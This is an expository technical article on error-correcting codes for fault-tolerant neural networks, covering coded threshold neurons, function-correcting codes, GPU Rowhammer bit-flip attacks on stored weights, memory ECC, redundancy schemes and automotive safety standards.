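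The distance from a codeword z to the new boundary is |v·z − μ| divided by the largest |vⱼ|, where v·z is the weighted sum. Raviv and colleagues prove that this kind of distance determines robustness. A coded neuron withstands every combination of t erasures and s flips with t + 2s ≤ r exactly when it classifies every intact input correctly, every codeword labelled +1 lies at least r from the boundary, and every codeword labelled −1 lies more than r from it.

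The proof uses the distance that the corruption moves the codeword, which is t + 2s. The label can change only if this move reaches the boundary. The conditions for the two labels differ because sign(0) counts as +1, so a codeword that lands exactly on the boundary keeps its label only if that label was +1.

The formula can understate the robustness because it ignores the fact that no bit can move by more than 2. Suppose the weights are 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the threshold is 0 and all seven bits are +1. The sum is 10 and the formula gives a distance of 2.5. But flipping the heavy bit lowers the sum only to 2, and the adversary then has to use the light bits. The codeword withstands any corruption with t + 2s ≤ 4. The exact theorem therefore uses only the part of the boundary inside the cube, where all corrupted strings lie.

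### Four encoders

The shortest code repeats the label m times. With all weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 0, the coded neuron withstands m − 1 erasures, so two bits are enough to withstand one erasure. This code is useless in practice, because the encoder has to classify the input before the neuron does. A layer of several neurons would also need a separate encoder for each neuron.

Replication sends the whole input several times. With ℓ copies, the weighted sum and the threshold both grow by a factor of ℓ while the largest weight stays the same, so every distance grows by a factor of ℓ. If every weight is +1 or −1, the possible sums are 2 apart, and a threshold midway between two of them puts the closest inputs at distance 1. Two copies raise this distance to 2, which is enough to tolerate any one erasure and uses 2n bits.

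For general weights, even computing the original distance is hard. If the threshold is 0, the distance is 0 exactly when the weights can be split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The designer may therefore not know how much protection the copies provide.

The Fourier encoder sends the product of every nonempty set of input bits, 2ⁿ − 1 bits in all. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of these products plus a constant. The weight of each product, called its Fourier coefficient, is the average over all inputs of the function times that product. If the coded neuron uses these coefficients as weights and moves the constant into the threshold, its sum is +1 or −1 on every codeword. The distance is then 1 divided by the largest coefficient.

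For majority on 101 bits, the largest coefficient is about 0.08 and the distance is 12.6, which is enough to tolerate 12 erasures or 6 flips. The codeword has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ bits, whereas 13 copies of the input give the same guarantee with 1,313 bits.

The parity encoder appends the product of all n bits. This table compares the four encoders for one erasure and a neuron with weights +1 and −1:

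| Encoder | Bits sent | With 100 inputs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label sent twice | 2 | 2 | Encoder has to classify the input |
| Input sent twice | 2n | 200 | Doubles the length |
| Fourier | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Impossible length |
| Parity | n + 1 | 101 | No guarantee against a flip |

Replication also works on parity codewords. Sending the parity codeword twice takes 2(n + 1) bits and gives a distance of 4, which protects against one flip and one erasure occurring together. With 100 inputs this takes 202 bits, while plain replication needs four copies, or 400 bits, for the same guarantee.

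### Why one parity bit is enough

Let k be the number of positions where the input bit and its weight have opposite signs. Each of these positions subtracts 1 from the weighted sum and every other position adds 1, so the sum is n − 2k. With the threshold midway between two possible sums, the sum minus the threshold is always odd, and the label changes when this difference moves between 1 and −1.

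If we multiply the check bit x₁x₂…xₙ by the product of all the weights, the result is +1 when k is even and −1 when k is odd. The check bit's contribution therefore alternates as k increases. We give it a weight of +1 or −1, chosen so that it adds 1 where the difference from the threshold is 1. At the next value of k, where the difference is −1, it subtracts 1:

| Sum minus threshold, without check bit | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
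|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of check bit | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum minus threshold, with check bit | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −6 | −6 |

Every value in the bottom row has the right sign and a size of at least 2. Since all weights have size 1, every codeword is at least 2 from the boundary. One erasure shifts the sum by 1, so it can't change the label.

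For the example neuron, the rule gives the check bit a weight of +1, and the coded neuron is sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂x₃):

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | Check bit | Coded sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
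| −1, −1, +1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The check bit raises the distance of six inputs from 1 to 2 and lowers that of the other two from 3 to 2. The coded sum is always exactly twice the label, so half of it is the neuron's Fourier expansion:

½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂x₃

For this neuron, the Fourier encoder sends seven products, but x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ get zero weight. Leaving them out gives the parity encoder.

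Flipping one bit changes the coded sum by 2. An input labelled +1 is still classified correctly after any single flip, because its sum falls to 0 at worst and sign(0) is +1. For each of the four inputs labelled −1, flipping any one of three codeword bits raises the sum from −2 to 0, which makes the output wrong. A better neuron or a decoder could not guarantee the right label, because two codewords with different labels can become the same word after one flip. Flipping x₁ in (+1, +1, +1, +1) gives (−1, +1, +1, +1), and so does flipping the check bit in (−1, +1, +1, −1).

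One parity bit serves a whole layer of neurons with weights +1 and −1, because the encoder is the same for every such neuron and only the sign of the check bit's weight depends on the neuron. Binarized neural networks, which limit weights and signals to these two values, consist entirely of such neurons. Raviv and colleagues imagine adding the redundancy to physical objects such as stop signs, so that it is in place before anyone attaches a sticker. The guarantee from a single parity bit would not cover a sticker that hides two of the encoded bits.

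They also describe n + 1 as the smallest length that withstands one erasure. This claim depends on their restriction to linear encoders, whose output bits are products of input bits, because the encoder that sends the label twice is shorter.

Under that restriction, the claim holds for any neuron that depends on all n bits. If a linear encoder gave two inputs the same codeword, flipping every bit where they differ would leave any input's codeword, and therefore its label, unchanged. This would be true even when the flips change all those bits from pushing the sum down to pushing it up, so those bits could never affect the label. Since the neuron depends on every bit, the codewords must all be different. If they had only n bits, they would use up all 2ⁿ strings, and one erasure would again force an error.

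### Neurons with other weights

Every threshold neuron has an equivalent with whole-number weights. Raviv and colleagues repeat each input bit |wᵢ| times, where wᵢ is its weight, so that every weight on the longer input is +1 or −1. They then append the parity bit of this longer string. Each codeword has |w₁| + … + |wₙ| + 1 bits, and the code has a distance of 2.

For example, sign(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs +1 when x₁ and at least one of the other bits are +1. The encoder sends x₁ twice, x₂ and x₃ once each, and a check bit equal to the product of those four bits, which is x₂x₃ because the two copies of x₁ cancel. The coded neuron, sign(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃ − 1), uses five bits and withstands the erasure of any one of them. The original neuron's distance is ½, so replication would need three copies of each input bit, or nine bits.

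If δ is the original distance, this scheme has more distance per bit than replication when

|w₁| + … + |wₙ| < 2n/δ − 1

With at least two inputs, this always holds if the closest sum is 1 away from the threshold. It can fail when the weights are larger than necessary. For weights 2, 2 and 2 with a threshold of 0, replication needs six bits and the parity scheme needs seven, but halving the weights reduces the number of bits the parity scheme needs to four.

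The method needs many bits when some weights have to be large. A neuron that compares two ten-bit numbers usually has weights of ±1, ±2, ±4 and so on up to ±512. To withstand one erasure, the parity scheme needs 2,047 bits, while replication needs 513 copies of the 20 inputs, or 10,260 bits.

### The least redundancy for one classifier

We can find the fewest bits that could ever be enough by letting the receiver use any decoding rule. *Function-Correcting Codes* (Lenz, Bitar and colleagues, 2021) studies a receiver that needs only the value of some function of the data. The paper gives the example of a stored neural network whose user cares about its classifications rather than its exact coefficients. The encoder sends the data unchanged, followed by extra bits.

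To withstand t flips, the encoder must create the separation described in the previous section, so that two codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 positions whenever the function assigns different values to their data.

If the function takes two values, the smallest number of extra bits that works is 2t, however long the data are. Fewer can't work because some pair of strings with different values differs in only one bit, so the extra bits have to supply the other 2t differences the guarantee requires.

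Appending the value 2t times is enough. The receiver computes the function from the data it received and takes a majority vote among that result and the 2t copies. The computed result can be wrong only if at least one flip changed the data, so at most t of the 2t + 1 votes are wrong. Sending the value without the data would take 2t + 1 copies.

To tolerate t erasures, codewords with different values must differ in at least t + 1 positions, and the same proof shows that t extra bits are necessary and sufficient for this. One parity bit therefore meets the minimum for one erasure, even though the parity encoder does not depend on the classifier.

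A threshold neuron doesn't need the vote, because the copies of the label can serve as extra inputs, each with a weight equal to the neuron's largest. Each copy adds 1 to the distance, so 2t copies withstand t flips as long as no original input lies exactly on the boundary. With two copies of its label, the example neuron uses five bits in total and withstands any one flip.

This minimum has limited practical use, because the encoder again has to compute the label. It helps when somebody classifies data while they are intact and wants the label to survive in storage with them, but not when a camera has to identify a road sign.

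The check bits don't always have to be copies of the label. *Function Correcting Codes for Maximally-Unbalanced Boolean Functions* (Pandey, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) studies functions such as OR, a threshold neuron that outputs 0 only if every bit is 0. To withstand one flip, the encoder can give the all-0s string the check bits 00. Strings with a single 1 must then get 11, strings with two 1s can get anything except 00, and all other strings can get any check bits. For three data bits, there are 432 optimal codes of this kind. In simulations with random noise, codes with the same worst-case guarantee had markedly different error rates.

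A classifier with more than two labels may need more redundancy. Lenz and colleagues show that 2t bits are still enough if no string has more than two different labels within 2t flips of it. A single bit, repeated 2t times, then indicates which of the two nearby labels is correct. *Function-Correcting Codes for Locally Bounded Functions* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers with a few more labels near each string. *Function-Correcting Codes for Sum-Rank Metric* (2026) adapts the repeated bit to data made of m-by-m matrices, where the size of an error is its rank. The minimum redundancy is then 2t/m extra matrices, rounded up.

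Knowing the function does not reduce the number of check symbols needed if each position can hold enough different symbols. Ly and Soljanin (2025), in *On the Redundancy of Function-Correcting Codes over Finite Fields*, prove that the minimum is then 2t. Ordinary Reed–Solomon-type codes already protect the entire data with 2t check symbols in this case.

*Function-Correcting Codes With Data Protection* (2025) proposes protecting the label more strongly than the data, which can save check bits when the input is binary. For 100 data bits, seven check bits are enough to correct one flip anywhere. Adding two copies of a two-valued label brings the total to nine extra bits and makes the label recoverable after two flips. Protecting all the data against two flips takes at least 13 extra bits.

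### One encoder for many classifiers

Neurons in a layer receive the same input, so one set of check bits should protect all their labels. In *Function-Correcting Partition Codes*, Rajput, Rajan and colleagues (2026) put two inputs in the same group if every function gives them the same value. A code that keeps different groups apart protects all the functions together. It needs at least as many check bits as any one of the functions needs alone, and at most as many as separate codes for each function need in total.

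In one of the paper's examples, two receivers need a rough count of the 1s among 35 bits, one in ranges of six and the other in ranges of nine. To withstand two flips, an ordinary code for all the data needs 46 bits in total, and two separate function-correcting codes need 43. A joint code, which protects the count in ranges of three, needs 39.

Many neurons can share a code if they differ only in their thresholds. When the weights are +1 and −1, the outputs of these neurons depend only on k, the number of positions where bit and weight have opposite signs, so the code only has to protect k. Lenz and colleagues show that three extra bits are enough for one flip, whatever the input length. As k increases, the check bits cycle through 000, 110 and 011. If two inputs have values of k that differ by 1 or 2, their check bits differ in two positions and the inputs themselves differ in at least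 one, for a total of at least three. If the values differ by 3 or more, the inputs already differ in at least three positions.

For a layer of L unrelated neurons, the encoder can append all L labels and one parity bit computed from them. The layer then withstands one flip with L + 1 extra bits. With 1,000 inputs, an ordinary code needs ten extra bits, so this method uses fewer only if the layer has at most eight neurons.

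If a family of neurons is large enough that any two inputs get different labels from at least one neuron, the encoder must keep all codewords at least 2t + 1 positions apart. It is then an ordinary error-correcting code and needs just as many check bits. The neurons with weights +1 and −1 form such a family because, for any string a, the neuron whose weights are the bits of a and whose threshold is n − 1 outputs +1 on a and −1 on every other string. An encoder that has to work for an unknown classifier must meet the same requirement.

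The Hamming bound limits how short such a code can be. Each of the 2ⁿ codewords needs its own set of strings within t flips, and these sets can't overlap. They must all fit among the 2ᵐ strings of m bits:

2ⁿ × (1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, t)) ≤ 2ᵐ

For 100 input bits, these are the extra bits needed:

| Flips to withstand | One two-valued label | All thresholds for one set of ±1 weights | Every neuron with ±1 weights |
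|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | at least 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 to 20 | at least 29 |
| 10 | 20 | 31 to 40 | at least 51 |

A Hamming code achieves the 7 bits in the top row. The last column assumes an ideal decoder, so coded neurons without one may need more bits.

Premlal and Rajan (2024), in *On Function-Correcting Codes*, prove a version of the Hamming bound for linear functions, whose output bits are parities of the input. Rajput, Mahak and Lalitha (2026), in *Generalized Function-Correcting Partition Codes*, let each function have its own level of protection and use linear programming to bound the number of extra bits. A designer could use such a code to protect a critical neuron in a layer more than the others.

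### Why not decode first and classify afterwards?

If the codewords for different inputs can still be told apart after corruption, a decoder can restore the original input and pass it to the unchanged neuron. This often takes far fewer bits. For the neuron that compares two ten-bit numbers, a decoder can repair one erasure with a single parity bit, which brings the total to 21 bits instead of 2,047. For 100 input bits and one flipped bit, a Hamming code with a decoder takes 107 bits, while sending the parity codeword twice takes 202.

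Even a small neuron may need extra bits if there is no decoder. With one parity bit, the neuron sign(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) has a four-bit codeword, from which a decoder can restore any erased bit. But no choice of weights and threshold lets a single neuron read that codeword correctly after every erasure. Let c be the weight of the check bit and μ the threshold. Since x₂ and x₃ have the same effect on the label, we can give both the same weight, b. If x₁ is missing, the neuron has to satisfy these conditions:

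- For (+1, +1, +1), label +1: 2b + c ≥ μ
- For (+1, +1, −1), label +1: −c ≥ μ
- For (−1, +1, +1), label −1: 2b − c < μ
- For (−1, +1, −1), label −1: c < μ

The first and last conditions require b to be positive, while the second and third require it to be negative. The five-bit codeword avoids this conflict because it contains two copies of x₁.

A decoder can also repair many losses beyond the guaranteed number. As Egan, LeGrow and colleagues (2023) explain in *Influences of some families of error-correcting codes*, erasures in a linear code are repairable unless they cover every 1 of some nonzero codeword. In the parity code, any two erasures do this. If the encoder instead sends a 100-bit input twice, two erasures are unrepairable only when they hit both copies of the same bit. The chance of that is 1 in 199 for two random erasures, and ten random erasures are repairable 79% of the time.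 Both codes guarantee repair of only one erasure, but replication, which adds 99 more bits than parity, is much more robust to random loss.

A decoder can only repair damage that happens before it runs, which is the main reason to do without one. If a connection between the decoder and the neuron breaks, the neuron loses an uncoded bit, and no rule for handling the loss can be right on every input. A coded neuron withstands the loss of any one of its own input connections. It doesn't need a circuit to find the broken connection, because a missing bit adds 0 to the sum. Inside a network, a design with decoders would need one before every layer, and the decoders could fail too.

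Decoding first is therefore better when the damage occurs before a reliable decoder, as in the memory chips discussed in the next section. Coded neurons are useful when the connections into the neuron can fail.

### What remains of *CodNN*'s open questions

Raviv and colleagues asked what the basic trade-off is between the number of inputs, the codeword length and the distance. Function-correcting codes answer this for a single two-valued classifier whose encoder can compute the label. The limits on ordinary codes apply to neurons that together distinguish all inputs. Neither result gives the exact trade-off for coded neurons that share one encoder and must work without a decoder.

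They also asked whether neurons with weights +1 and −1 can exceed the distance of 2/(n + 1) per codeword bit that parity achieves. Raviv later linked the problem to linear codes with restricted weight patterns, but the resulting worst-case guarantee was again parity's protection against one erasure.

An averaging argument limits how much better a linear encoder could do. If a neuron outputs each label equally often, the threshold cancels when we average the label times the coded sum over all inputs. Each codeword bit contributes at most the size of its weight times the size of its Fourier coefficient. The smallest distance can't exceed the average, so the distance per codeword bit is at most the neuron's largest Fourier coefficient.

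For the three-input example, this limit is ½. Parity reaches it with a distance of 2 on four bits, so no linear encoder can do better. For majority on 101 bits, the limit is about 0.08 per bit and parity achieves about 0.02. Another linear encoder might therefore be up to four times as efficient, and the possible improvement grows as √n.

Two further questions are about other families of neurons and other activation functions. The repetition scheme works for every threshold neuron, but its length depends on the size of the weights. Raviv found the best weights for average-case robustness with any classifier and any code. A later section uses these weights without check bits.

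The exact guarantee doesn't carry over to smooth activation functions. A sigmoid, a smooth version of the sign function, changes its output whenever its sum changes, so losing any bit with a nonzero weight alters the output at least slightly. A guarantee for such neurons would have to limit the size of the error.

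## Critical hardware: redundancy in memory and inside the network

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so in hardware, a broken wire between two layers removes an input bit from a neuron. One lost bit can therefore force an error inside the network as well as at its input. Raviv and colleagues consider faults in these internal connections a better model of hardware failure than damage to the network's first input. Faults can also change the weights stored in hardware.

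### Faulty inputs and faulty weights

An input fault affects one classification, while a weight fault affects every classification until somebody restores the weight. If the first weight of the example neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) changes from +1 to −1, the effect is the same as flipping x₁ on every input. The neuron is then wrong on the four inputs where x₂ = x₃.

A weight that drops to 0 has the same effect as an erased input. For neurons with weights of +1 and −1, a guarantee against input faults therefore also covers the same number of flipped or missing weights. The guarantee does not extend to floating-point weights, which most networks use, because one wrong bit can make a weight thousands of times larger.

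Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. The attack exploits a weakness of memory chips called Rowhammer, which lets one user's program flip bits in another user's data. The victims were five image classifiers that stored each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For a typical weight smaller than 1, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Changing a fraction bit has a much smaller effect. These are the classifiers' accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes:

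| Network | Intact | Top exponent bit flipped | One fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. Each figure for a damaged network is the worst of 50 attempts, in which the same faulty memory cell fell on different weights. When the fault flipped the top exponent bit, it took eight attempts on average to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy. A random flip would hit that bit only one time in 16, so the average damage from one flip is much smaller than the worst.

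The weights themselves need protection here, because check bits on the neuron's inputs would not help. The coded neurons of the previous section withstand a connection that disappears, but not one that becomes 65,536 times as strong.

NVIDIA, which makes these GPUs, responded by urging customers to turn on error-correcting memory, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory and is off by default.

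### How memory corrects one error and detects two

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside each block of data. The usual type corrects any single flip in a block and detects any two, which requires a code with minimum distance 4. The simplest such code stores four copies of one bit. If 0000 becomes 0001, the majority is still right. If it becomes 0011, the tie reveals an error but not the original value. If it becomes 0111, the decoder follows the majority and wrongly changes the remaining 0 to 1.

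A code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 does the same for four data bits with only four check bits. Number the first seven positions from 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even within its own group:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

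An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. The data 1011 become 01100110.

The groups reflect how each position number breaks down into 1s, 2s and 4s. Since 5 = 4 + 1, position 5 belongs to the groups of checks 4 and 1. After a single flip among the first seven positions, the numbers of the failed checks therefore add up to the position of the error:

| Positions flipped | Failed checks | Total number of 1s | Decoder's response |
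|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 5 back, which is right |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 1 | Odd | Flips position 1, which is wrong |

An even total with a failed check means that at least two bits have flipped. Three flips make the total odd, so the decoder treats them as a single flip. In the bottom row, it flips a fourth bit and returns the data 0110 instead of 1011. The result is a valid codeword, so later checks don't detect the error.

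NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from the GPU's behaviour that each 16 bytes of data have one byte of check bits. If that is right, the code can't both correct every single-bit error and detect every double-bit error. Doing both requires a minimum distance of 4. Removing one check bit from such a code would leave a distance of at least 3 with 128 data bits and seven check bits, which the Hamming bound rules out. Nine check bits would be enough.

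### When the number of flips exceeds the budget

The 2025 attack produced only eight flips across the four memory banks it targeted, each in a different row of memory, so error correction was enough to stop it. A stronger version, which the same group published in August 2026, produced tens of thousands. Lin and colleagues tested it on four models of workstation GPU with error correction turned off, and counted how many 16-byte blocks contained more flips than the code could correct. The fourth column shows roughly how many double errors to expect if the same number of flips had landed at random:

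| GPU | Flips in four banks | Double errors found | Double errors expected at random | Triple errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 49 | 0 |

If F flips are spread at random over N blocks, the expected number of double errors is F²/(2N), so doubling the flips quadruples the expected double errors. The tested banks held about 17 million blocks on the first three GPUs and 34 million on the A6000. Random placement would give about 335 double errors in total, and there were 387. The attack therefore produced double errors mainly because it caused so many flips.

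This also explains why the same code works well against natural faults. NVIDIA's *ECC State Control* describes error correction as a check on bit errors from natural environmental factors. If ten bits flip at random in a gigabyte of memory, the chance that any two fall in the same 16-byte block is less than one in a million. At the A5000's rate of about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, we would expect about a thousand pairs sharing a block.

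Lin and colleagues then repeated the attack with error correction turned on, but only on the A6000, because the other three GPUs were rented and the provider didn't allow it. The memory reported 94 errors that it could not correct. In one other case, it treated three flips as a single correctable error and flipped a fourth bit, so the program continued with wrong data.

On these GPUs, even a detected error ends every running program and forces a reset. If such an error occurred about once an hour and a cloud machine took about 20 minutes to recover, the GPU would be unavailable 23% of the time. Programs could also keep using the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped them. Lin and colleagues used both detected and silent errors to take control of the host computer. According to NVIDIA, the software on newer server GPUs can contain some uncorrectable errors and end only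 the affected application.

The attack caused no flips on the newer GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, or on those with other types of memory. For vulnerable GPUs, they suggest codes that can correct several wrong bits, although these need more storage and memory bandwidth. Such codes could still correct only a limited number of wrong bits, so they also recommend hardware that prevents the flips. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), NVIDIA currently advises users to keep error correction on, isolate the GPU from the host's memory, monitor error counts and restrict untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, warned its members that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem.

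### Three copies and a vote

Error-correcting memory protects stored bits but does not catch errors in arithmetic. *CodeNet* (Dutta, Low and Grover, 2019) presents codes for training, during which an undetected fault can make a processor return a result far from the correct one. For a network already in use, the oldest remedy is von Neumann's vote among three copies, now called triple modular redundancy.

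The failure rate depends on how often the copies vote. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each of which fails independently 1% of the time. A single copy then fails 63% of the time. If three copies vote only at the end, 70% of the time at least two have failed, so the vote does worse than a single copy. If they vote after every layer and the voting circuits never fail, the failure rate drops to about 3%.

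Real voting circuits do fail. If each one gives the wrong answer with probability ε, repeated rounds of voting can hold the error rate at

½ × (1 − √((1 − 6ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)))

For ε = 1%, this is about 1.03%, slightly more than the voting circuit's own error rate. For ε = 10%, it is 14.6%. Von Neumann's limit is one in six because above that value of ε the quantity under the root is negative and no stable error rate below 50% exists.

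The last voting circuit is always a weak point. Von Neumann's other method, multiplexing, avoids relying on a single voting circuit by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires and every gate with a bank of gates. A bundle represents 1 if nearly all its wires carry 1, and 0 if nearly all carry 0. After each operation, another bank of gates combines wires from random places in the bundle to bring it closer to full agreement. If a few gates fail, a few more wires carry wrong values, and the next stage corrects most of them.

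Both methods assume that faults are independent. An adversary who can choose which components fail can corrupt the same value in two of the three copies, or more than half of one bundle. Triple redundancy still guarantees the right answer after any fault confined to one copy, as long as the voting circuit works.

For a layer of neurons with weights +1 and −1, Raviv and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less hardware, a single gate that computes a parity bit from the layer's outputs. It protects the next layer against one missing connection per neuron, but it doesn't help if a neuron's output is already wrong when it reaches the gate.

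### A noise threshold for neural networks

Voting works well when a signal is either right or wrong. If 101 copies of a bit are each wrong 10% of the time, a reliable majority vote fails less than once in 10²² trials. Analog signals are harder to protect because every copy is slightly off. Averaging 100 copies cuts the noise only to a tenth, and the next layer adds more.

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* with a code modelled on grid cells, the brain cells that represent an animal's location. The code stores a number as its position within several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, 8 is stored as the remainders 2, 3 and 1. If only the numbers from 0 to 14 can occur, any two remainders identify the number, so the code still works if one is lost. When all the positions are noisy, the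 decoder chooses the number that fits them best.

The network computes on these encoded values and corrects them after each operation. The neurons that encode and decode the values are noisy too. Zlokapa and colleagues prove that if both the noise and the chance of a failed connection are below certain thresholds, a network of faulty neurons can carry out a computation of any length with arbitrarily small error. Simulating a circuit of N gates with total error probability ε takes a number of neurons proportional to N log(N/ε).

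To estimate the thresholds, they built NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to compute any logical function. An established construction can make such gates reliable if each fails less than (3 − √7)/4 of the time, or about 9%. They looked for the noise levels at which their neural gate's failure rate stayed below that limit. With ten cycles, each repeated 3,000 times, the gate tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the failure of about 70% of connections. They estimate the corresponding levels in real neurons at 0.5 and 50%.

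The method tolerates the loss of 70% of connections when they fail at random. This doesn't make it stronger than the guarantees in the previous section, because an adversary allowed to remove far fewer connections could cut all those leading into one output. The method also uses 30,000 signals to represent one value. It shows that reliable networks of unreliable neurons are possible, but it isn't yet a practical design for a chip.

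### Redundancy in the weights themselves

Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, protect a network without adding weights. They slightly adjust the trained weights to satisfy a set of linear equations, then use the equations to find and repair damage. One requirement is that the weights in each column add up to zero, so the layer's outputs before the activation function also add up to zero.

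Take a layer with two inputs and three outputs:

| | Weight for x₁ | Weight for x₂ | Output for x₁ = x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron C | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If neuron B's second weight changes from 3 to 7, its output becomes 8 and the outputs add up to 4, which reveals a fault. The weights for x₂ also add up to 4, so the error must be in that column. Finding the row requires further equations that mix weights from the whole layer. The decoder looks for the smallest total change to the weights, measured by l1 distance, that makes every equation hold again. This favours a few large changes over many small ones, which suits memory faults that damage only a few weights.

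Lu and colleagues tested the method on the first layer of a network for handwritten digits and the last layer of a network for CIFAR-10. They added large random errors to randomly chosen weights and small errors to two of the layer's outputs. Accuracy stayed nearly unchanged with up to 210 wrong weights, which is 0.1% of the 200,704 weights in the digit network's layer and 4% of the 5,120 in the CIFAR-10 network's layer. Without added errors, the CIFAR-10 network was 93.18% accurate.

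The redundancy comes from giving up some freedom in choosing the weights. In the CIFAR-10 layer, 512 column sums and 500 random equations restrict the 5,120 weights, removing about a fifth of that freedom. The network loses little accuracy, which suggests that the layer had more freedom than it needed.

The method has no worst-case guarantee, because the decoder runs only if the outputs do not add up to zero. An adversary can add 4 to one weight and subtract 4 from another in the same column, and the outputs will still add up to zero on every input. Random errors almost never cancel exactly. The method also corrects a faulty computation by repeating it with the repaired weights, which works only if the second computation is right.

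### Do critical systems need the worst case?

Raviv and colleagues give neuromorphic computing as an example of a critical application that needs worst-case robustness. Each neuron on a neuromorphic chip is a physical part that can fail separately, and *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) argues that only a proof can cover every combination of failures. To confirm by testing that a chip with 150 neurons still works after losing any 50 of them, we would have to try about 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations, each with every possible input.

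But if neurons fail at random, we don't need to cover every neuron. If a chip passes tests on 300 random combinations of failures and inputs, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such combinations cause an error. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 100 million do would take about 300 million tests. So a proof is still useful when the acceptable failure rate is very low, even if the faults are random.

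Safety standards for cars set limits of this probabilistic kind. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D. Texas Instruments (2020) lists its targets for random hardware failures:

| Level | Highest failure rate | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 FIT | 90% | 60% |
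| C | 100 FIT | 97% | 80% |
| D | 10 FIT | 99% | 90% |

One FIT is one failure per billion hours, according to In Compliance Magazine. At 10 FIT, a car driven for 10,000 hours has a one in 10,000 chance of such a failure. The 2018 edition of the standard averages the rate over the system's operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). The single-point metric measures how well the design avoids or controls faults that would cause danger on their own. The latent metric does the same for hidden faults that become dangerous when another fault occurs. Even level D allows up to 1% of the relevant fault rate to fall outside the single-point protection.

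ISO 26262 therefore requires evidence that the remaining risk is "sufficiently low", as the chip maker Infineon describes it, rather than proof that the system can survive every possible fault. Engineers may also evaluate each possible cause of danger separately instead of calculating one overall rate.

A worst-case guarantee can help meet such a target. If a system withstands every combination of faults within its budget, its chance of failure is at most the chance that the faults exceed that budget. Suppose each bit in a 136-bit memory block flips independently with probability one in a billion between repairs. Without error correction, the chance that the block contains an error is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. A code that corrects any single flip reduces the chance of an uncorrected error to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. These figures hold for any data in the block, so nobody has to predict the system's inputs.

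The calculation depends on the flips being independent. A voltage drop can disturb all three copies of a circuit at once, and a damaged chip can corrupt many neighbouring bits. Designers can reduce this risk by separating the copies physically and spreading each codeword over several chips.

This framework does not cover deliberate faults. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* defines random hardware failures as unintentional and following a probability distribution. Engineers cannot measure a failure rate for an attacker's choices in advance. The attacked A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, or a billion FIT, which engineers could not have predicted from its record under ordinary use.

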